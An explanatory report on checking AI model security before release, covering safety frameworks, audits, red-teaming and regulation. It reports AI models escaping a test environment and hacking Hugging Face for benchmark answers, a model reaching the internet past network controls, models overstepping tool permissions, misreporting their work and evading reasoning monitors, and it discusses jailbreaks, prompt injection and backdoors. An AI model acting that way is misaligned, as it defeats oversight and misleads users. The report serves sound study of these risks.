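# Verifying the Security of AI Models Before Deployment: Policies, Audits and Regulation

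## What verifying a model's security means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out tasks on computers without a person involved at each step. Before releasing a model, a developer usually makes claims about it, such as that nobody has tampered with it or that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. Verification means checking such a claim against evidence that does not rest only on the developer's word. The developer's own staff, hired testers, independent auditors and government institutes all do some of this work, under arrangements that range from voluntary promises to binding law. How much a passed check should reassure anyone depends on what the checker examined.

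### Models, weights and deployment

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how far the output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to teach a finished model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can fine-tune it again to remove the refusals.

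Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model (closed weights), while others publish the weights (open weights). In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper and says some companies control every interaction a customer has with it, while others let the customer take it home.

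Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is limited to the company that built the model, where engineers may use it to write code before customers have access.

Checking a model differs from testing ordinary software because training produces the model's behaviour. A programmer writes a payroll program line by line to match a description of what it should do, so a tester who finds a wrong payslip can trace it to a faulty line. No line in a model's weights holds the rule "refuse to write malware", and there is no full description of correct behaviour to test against. Large conventional programs also have gaps in their specifications, so this last difference is partly one of degree. Product certification is also a poor template. An inspector can test one kettle and expect the rest of the production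 run to behave like it, but a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this variability among the limits on repeating a test. It also says that repeating a test often reveals problems, such as a model's surprising sensitivity to small changes of wording that the first testers did not explore.

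### Four properties under one word

"Model security" covers four properties here: integrity, confidentiality of the weights, safeguards that resist misuse, and conduct within authorised limits.

Integrity means that nobody has altered or swapped the model without permission. Specialists worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, someone could secretly add training data that makes a coding model write secure code except in files that name a particular bank, where it leaves a vulnerability. A simpler failure is substitution, in which a customer pays for a coding service that names an expensive model, but the provider runs a cheaper one. *CertClaim* (2026) treats the model's name as a testable claim. Testing it is difficult because the genuine model runs in several authorised set-ups whose outputs differ. A test that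 allows only small differences from one set-up's outputs would wrongly flag honest providers that use another, while a test that allows large differences would miss substitutes derived from the genuine model. The paper proposes collecting several kinds of evidence and accepting the claim only if a single authorised set-up explains all of them.

Confidentiality fails when an intruder copies the weights. The thief can then run the model without an account, and the developer cannot monitor the copy. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below level 3. The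 Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its report. The report described exposure to theft but did not say that any had occurred.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse, such as trained refusals, filters that block requests, account checks and monitoring. There is direct evidence that they can fail. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the platforms gave investigators information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information for attacking the electrical grid. Each test took less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, with refusals, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

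GAO's tests show that the safeguards could be bypassed, but not how often ordinary users would bypass them. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the platforms.

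Part of verifying a model's security is checking that it stays within authorised limits when it can act. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the models were after the answers to a benchmark. No malicious customer was involved. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (CBS News, 2026).

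Writers on the subject often use "security" to mean only some of these properties. On the RAND scale, it means how well a company guards its model's weights. In the American AI Security Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, it concerns the harm a model could do. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, government reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company could do well by one meaning and badly by the other. The two still depend on each other, because a thief who has the weights can strip the safeguards, and a good score for refusing harmful requests then no longer applies to the stolen copy.

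### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

The terms for checking security are as ambiguous as "security" itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, gives the most careful definitions. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model, a system or the organisation running it. For example, a tester might give a model 100 hacking exercises and find that it solves 30. Verification, by contrast, starts from a claim, such as that the model falls below the company's danger threshold for hacking, and checks whether it is true. The score of 30 may serve as evidence if the exercises resemble real attacks and the tester drew out the model's full capabilities.

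An audit is broader. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. For a third-party audit of an AI developer, Brundage and colleagues also require access to non-public information. Assurance is the confidence that the check justifies. It comes in degrees, which Brundage and colleagues propose to express on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

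A lot of confusion comes from treating the first of these as the last. In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that output tests can show that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it. They accept that output tests are often adequate for narrower matters such as bias or specified robustness. Their logic seems right, and it means that how much any test can support a claim depends largely on how the claim is worded.

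### The five elements of a check

Any system of checks, whether a company policy or a statute, has five elements: a claim, evidence for or against it, access to that evidence, a checker, and a consequence if the claim fails the check. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not help an unauthorised user break into a network.

Nobody can check that sentence as written. It does not specify the model's version or whether the filters around it are switched on. "Will not help" could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it has the skill and refuses, and these call for different tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first assess what the model can do and, if it crosses a threshold, assess whether the safeguards hold. "Unauthorised" is also hard to apply, because a defender and an attacker may type the same request. CBS News reported that when Hugging Face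 investigated the July break-in, safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked its reverse engineering as if it were an attack, and the company turned to open-weight models. A checkable claim might read: "Version 4, served through our website with all filters on, gives a user without a vetted account no working attack steps within 40 hours of expert effort."

The evidence would then come largely from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to try to make it fail. One successful attack refutes the claim, but failed attacks support it only to a limited degree. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate *p* could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 attempts that is about 1%, or some 1,000 harmful answers per 100,000 similar requests. This bound understates the risk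 from real attackers, who adjust whatever nearly worked instead of choosing requests at random. In GAO's tests, the safeguards of all four platforms reacted before the investigators got through, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have passed all four.

A checker's level of access determines what evidence they can see. Seth and Sankarapu describe levels that range from sending prompts and reading the answers, through seeing the developer's documents, towards examining the weights and internal workings. A tester who can only send prompts could find an attack that works, but could not tell whether the developer had found others and left them out of its report, or whether the version under test is the one customers will get. This problem is acute for New York State's new testing programme, based at Binghamton University. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*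 points out that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot test unreleased models.

Choosing who checks a model involves a tradeoff between knowledge and independence. The developer's staff know the model best, but their employer wants to launch it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a release date. An outside firm is freer of that pressure but usually sees less. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a point for claims about breaking into networks, since some of the most relevant knowledge of attack methods is probably secret.

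The last element, the consequence, is the easiest to leave out. If the red team breaks the model in six hours, the developer might delay the release, repair the filters and test again, restrict the model to vetted customers, or publish the result and launch anyway. As of late 2026, a US executive order and a proposed bill treat the consequence differently. President Trump's order of 2 June directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licence or permit. The proposed Gottheimer–Lawler bill would oblige developers to submit such models to the National Security Agency and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Testers might do identical work under both, but a bad result would normally hold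 up the release only under the bill.

### Why before release, and why that is not enough

The argument for checking models before release begins with the fact that some harm cannot be undone. It is strongest for open weights, because the developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A developer that keeps the weights closed has some control, since it can withdraw the model or close accounts. Anthropic did this after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, but it could not take back what those users had already learned.

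The other argument for checking a model before launch is that the checker has more leverage then. The developer wants permission, or at least a clean report, and will do some work to get it. Once customers have built products on the model, withdrawing it hurts them too. Some evidence suggests that early checks get results. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. But the checker has this leverage only if it can delay the launch. Otherwise, the launch date puts pressure on the checker. Even the Gottheimer–Lawler bill gives the government only 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer go ahead if the reviewers run out of time.

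Checking a model only at release can also miss risks that arise before or after it. Developers keep changing the model and the software around it after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. With open weights, a check of the safeguards applies to the model as the developer published it, but users may run a different version. Before release, a thief can copy the weights as soon as training has produced them, and the developer may deploy the model internally long before any customer has access. The Hugging Face break-in came out of an internal test, which a review limited to what customers receive would not have had to cover.

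## How developers decide whether a model may be released

The company that built a new model is the first to check it, and this check is often decisive. Large developers carry it out under a safety framework, a written policy that links measured capabilities to required safeguards and to the decision to release. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them. OpenAI now addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

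### From a named risk to a decision

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI starts by naming the risks it will track: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the development of better models. This choice matters because a risk left off the list is never compared with a threshold. In the same version, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

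OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* then sets two capability thresholds for each tracked risk. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

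Words such as "many" and "well-protected" can be interpreted in different ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticizes the High threshold for cyberattacks because it depends on a model automating the work, when a model might make human attackers far more effective before it can automate anything.

The next step is to test whether the model has reached a threshold, and a weak test gives a falsely reassuring answer. Suppose a model solves a hacking exercise on 20% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts, as an attacker could, and counts the best result will record a success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not used the best of several attempts, or had not let the model reason step by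 step. Anthropic (2026) keeps that admission in its public log of policy changes, along with its view that the risk of having substantially underestimated the models was low.

Under the framework, if the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. This second rule partly closes the gap left by checking a model only on the day of release. According to the same commentary, the directions for misuse safeguards are fine, but the level of assurance they must reach is very unclear.

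Finally, the developer documents the results, and someone decides whether to release the model. Most of what the public learns about the decision comes from a system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model.

Anthropic used to work in much the same way, with capability levels and required protections for each. Since February 2026 its policy has centred on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all the models it has deployed. The change came after thresholds had become hard to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the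 model instead of relying on that judgement alone.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before it launches a model that has reached one of these levels.

### Who decides, who may object and what outsiders see

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence. It can recommend approval or ask for more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that each model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to customers, but it says only that determinations "may be reviewed"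 with the advisory group.

Who does the underlying work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic gives more people a formal way to object. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, with rules protecting them from retaliation, or ask informally whether something would be a breach. These measures provide a check on what the company writes about its models, but as Anthropic describes them, none includes the power to veto a release.

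Outsiders mostly see the evidence only after the decision is final. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), obedience to restrictions and deception of users, and it includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. It is dated 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release the model, so a reader who found a flaw in the argument could complain but not delay the launch. Readers may also see Anthropic's Risk Reports with passages removed, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, has a section on redactions.

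### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models when it released GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, internal tests and expert assessments of the unfinished model showed a large advance in hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level.

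This wording shifts the burden of proof. OpenAI began to treat Astra as Critical although it had not shown that the model was. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent, including training and testing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused.

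The same post reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and a program rewards the results. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the threshold was not the only thing slowing OpenAI down. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI designated its model Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently revealed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.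 Experts then directed it to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

A working attack is strong evidence because it proves that the capability exists. OpenAI had to judge whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems, and it chose the cautious interpretation.

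The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is weaker. OpenAI had two dangers to cover: people misusing Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To test for misuse, OpenAI ran a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account monitoring around the model would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. To test for unrequested harmful actions, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard hacking exercises and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The comparison is informative because both models faced the same tests, but good conduct in a simulation rules out bad conduct elsewhere only as far as the simulation resembles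 real work and the model takes it to be real.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards met its standard and released the model two days later. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, followed in November. OpenAI also rated it Critical and released it only to vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

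OpenAI released the model despite the Critical rating, which changed the conditions of development, delayed some training and narrowed access. The launch came less than four weeks after the "cannot rule out" statement. At every point, OpenAI judged whether its own work was good enough.

### The model OpenAI held back

Later that month, the same company decided against a release. It had planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but in late September several news organisations reported that it had cancelled the release. They included the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and the New York Times, as cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

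Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, gave the fullest explanation of why the company withheld its new ChatGPT model. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), she said OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes went too far and tried to use tools or services without permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had and had not done. These faults make each other worse, because a user who is misled about what the model did may never find out that it overstepped, and so may never correct it.

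The reported reasons concern the model's conduct, the fourth property of model security, rather than a newly crossed capability threshold. The case shows that an internal check can stop the release of a commercially valuable product. The useful standard was a comparison with the previous model, because the new one did worse on some measures.

Within two months, on 17 November, OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the company's explanation that it held back the previous model because that model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, and the blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests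 of whether a model behaves as its developer intends (alignment), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted its refusals in response.

The first of these regressions is awkward for OpenAI, because poor reporting was one of its two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The two decisions may still be consistent, because the card compares GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6, and GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than either. But OpenAI's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 contains no number, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI changed the standard. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly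 but is pessimistic about the results, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score is probably worse.

### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to explain why a model's test scores justify releasing it, which the scores alone cannot do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan also tie the argument to a particular context, so a case for a model that customers use behind filters would not cover the same model running without filters in a laboratory.

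Astra's figures can illustrate how such a case might work. The top claim could be that a user without a vetted account will almost never get a working attack out of the model. Three claims, backed by test results, might support it: the model refuses most requests for an attack, a filter blocks most of what the model does not refuse, and account monitoring stops most of what passes the filter. Suppose the refusals miss 8.5% of attempts, as in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, and the filter and the monitoring each miss 10% of what reaches them (invented figures). If the layers fail independently, about 0.085% of attempts succeed. If the same disguise gets past all three layers, the figure could be as high as 8.5%.

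Both calculations use the same scores, but only one assumes that the layers fail independently. A safety case has to state that assumption, which a table of results can leave out, so reviewers know what to challenge. However, a well-organised safety case can look rigorous even when it rests on a poor assumption, and the people who write it usually want it to succeed.

On 28 September, as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra was coming out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the check from the end of development to the middle. The timing was linked to a security incident. Eight days earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training had got round OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet, and the company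 had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Developers are assessing models with no close precedent, so they lack the kind of evidence that aircraft engineers have from decades of data on how wings crack.

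By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which tracks research jobs across the company. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, which the servers check before they let the model produce any output. If a monitor stops the job, output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse all requests. This makes the safety case hard to skip, but the servers can only check that somebody approved it, and the quality of its argument still depends on who reviewed it.

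### A rule its author can change

The main objection is that developers write and apply their own release rules and can also amend them, so a company that finds a requirement inconvenient can change it instead of breaking it.

Developers can loosen their own release rules through small amendments without acting in bad faith. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late, disclosed this, and extended the interval to six months in the next version. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The explanation is plausible, but a bank that missed a regulator's deadline could not have changed it. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that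 OpenAI announced in August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, less than two weeks after it first said that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level.

A pledge to pause development matters most in a close race, when keeping it could put a company behind its competitors. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped it. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

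The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer argues that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause even if nobody else did, and blames Anthropic for that impression. The writer also claims that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and welcomes the new reports and the move towards outside review. GovAI cautiously defends the rewrite too. It prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company will not keep, but thinks that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its rivals react.

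In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and the old pledge was valuable because it restricted it. Anthropic did use the freedom later in the year. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as independent of any safety incident.

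On this evidence, the objection is right about the companies' commitment but too harsh about how they have behaved. Both companies slowed down in 2026 to their own disadvantage to some degree, and OpenAI gave up a finished product. Outsiders can't tell from either record what the company will do next time, when the rival may be closer or the product worth more. A published framework at least lets them see when a company weakens its promises. Anthropic lists earlier versions of its framework alongside the current one and logs the changes, so readers can compare the old promises with the new ones.

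OpenAI replies that no company can solve the problem alone. It says, for example, that it had to decide to pause its own training without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. In a proposal published around 1 December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards requiring every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed capability limit. Companies that take precautions would then no longer lose ground to less careful competitors.

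The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' values to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and InfoCom notes that nobody outside the company can verify them.

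## Acceptable-use rules and tests of the safeguards that enforce them

People who sign up to use a model agree to an acceptable-use policy, which lists what they may not do with it. As part of a contract, the policy gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it does not stop anyone from typing a forbidden request. Safeguards have to block those requests, so checking before release whether a model can be misused mostly means testing its safeguards.

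### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid weapons development, fraud, breaking into other people's systems and many other uses. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to train competing ones or to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and credit without human review. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access, though they can appeal. OpenAI sometimes grants a partner an exception, which covers only the approved use.

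Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers many of the same topics but is more specific about hacking. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, but allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Whether a request breaks the rule can therefore depend on the owner's permission, which the model usually cannot confirm.

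Developers of open-weight models can write similar bans into a licence. These bans are harder to enforce because the developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, have no accounts to close, and cannot stop users from removing the safeguards.

### Turning a rule into a requirement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models and publishes guidance for developers who test their own. The method in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins by rewriting the rule. "Users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". This changes the rule from a user's duty to a property of the system, which a tester can try to disprove. AISI also recommends that the developer state which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them.

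The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other defences effective over time. It gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

Large developers usually combine several safeguards. A test before release can settle more about some of them than about others.

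| Safeguard | What a test before release can show | What only use can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals: the model declines harmful requests | How often it declines under known attacks and the testers' new ones | Whether attackers find something the testers missed |
| Classifiers: separate programs block harmful requests or answers | How many attacks and how many harmless requests they block | Whether they keep up with new attacks |
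| Identity checks: the developer confirms who holds an account | Whether false documents get through | Whether someone steals or lends a genuine account |
| Tiered access: vetted users get looser filters | Whether ordinary accounts can reach the looser settings | Whether vetted users keep to their stated purpose |
| Monitoring: staff and programs look for misuse across conversations | Whether staged misuse raises an alarm | How long real misuse lasts before anyone notices |
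| Account bans: the developer cuts off offenders | Whether the ban takes effect | Whether offenders return under another name |

Tests before release can miss misuse through stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking identities at sign-up would not have caught them, because they were using somebody else's account.

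Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's output to train another model. This may be because the safeguards are strong, or because fewer people had access to Mythos. Anthropic's findings also cover only the misuse it noticed.

### Looser filters for vetted users

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills from a model, so developers increasingly ask who the user is. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Updated Privacy Policy to Include Identity Verification for Claude Users* reports that from July 2026 Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to ask consumers to verify their age or identity. Anthropic has a separate scheme for security professionals, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

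The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and the development of attack tools. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. An in-house team must provide evidence of its employer's security programme and its own expertise. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Extortion and attacks that knock a service offline remain forbidden at every tier.

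The scheme also addresses stolen keys. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have cut short the three-week theft, unless the thieves had also stolen the replacement keys.

Vetting is harder to check than a filter because the evidence mostly shows applicants' competence rather than their honesty. Applicants can cite bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. One of the attackers in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, their record would have looked like an honest researcher's.

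### A safeguard test from start to finish

The earlier example of a checkable claim was that version 4 of a model, with all filters on, withstands 40 hours of expert effort. This claim already specifies the version, the safeguards and the time.

The developer still has to specify what the attacker knows and can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a model's output, those who also see the scores it assigns to possible outputs, and those who have the weights and can observe its internal workings. A customer on a website sees only the output. Telling the testers how the filters work may still be sensible, because real attackers have months to find out, while the testers have a week.

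The red team can then attack the layers separately or together, and these tests measure different things. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI left out the production classifiers to measure the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. One test used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models. Half came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra could not do well on those prompts simply by having learned that attacker's habits. In another test, the attackers read Astra's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns.

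The scoring method can change the verdict. For the attackers that adjusted, OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood all *n* attempts, which is much harsher than taking an average. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, averaged over queries, but an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰).

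Testers must also decide what counts as breaking the safeguards. One forbidden answer may be a fluke, so many testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI looks for attacks that make the model answer almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer is not the same as risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The developer should set the scoring rule before the test. Otherwise, it could choose a rule that lets it pass after seeing the results.

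If the red team succeeds, the developer repairs the safeguards and the testers try again with both old and new attacks. Retesting is easily missed in the rush to launch. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

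### How long safeguards hold

When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but in some cases finding them took much longer than before. For two models released six months apart, AISI measured how long an expert needed to get answers to requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes with the earlier model, using a publicly known attack, and over seven hours with the later one, which required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

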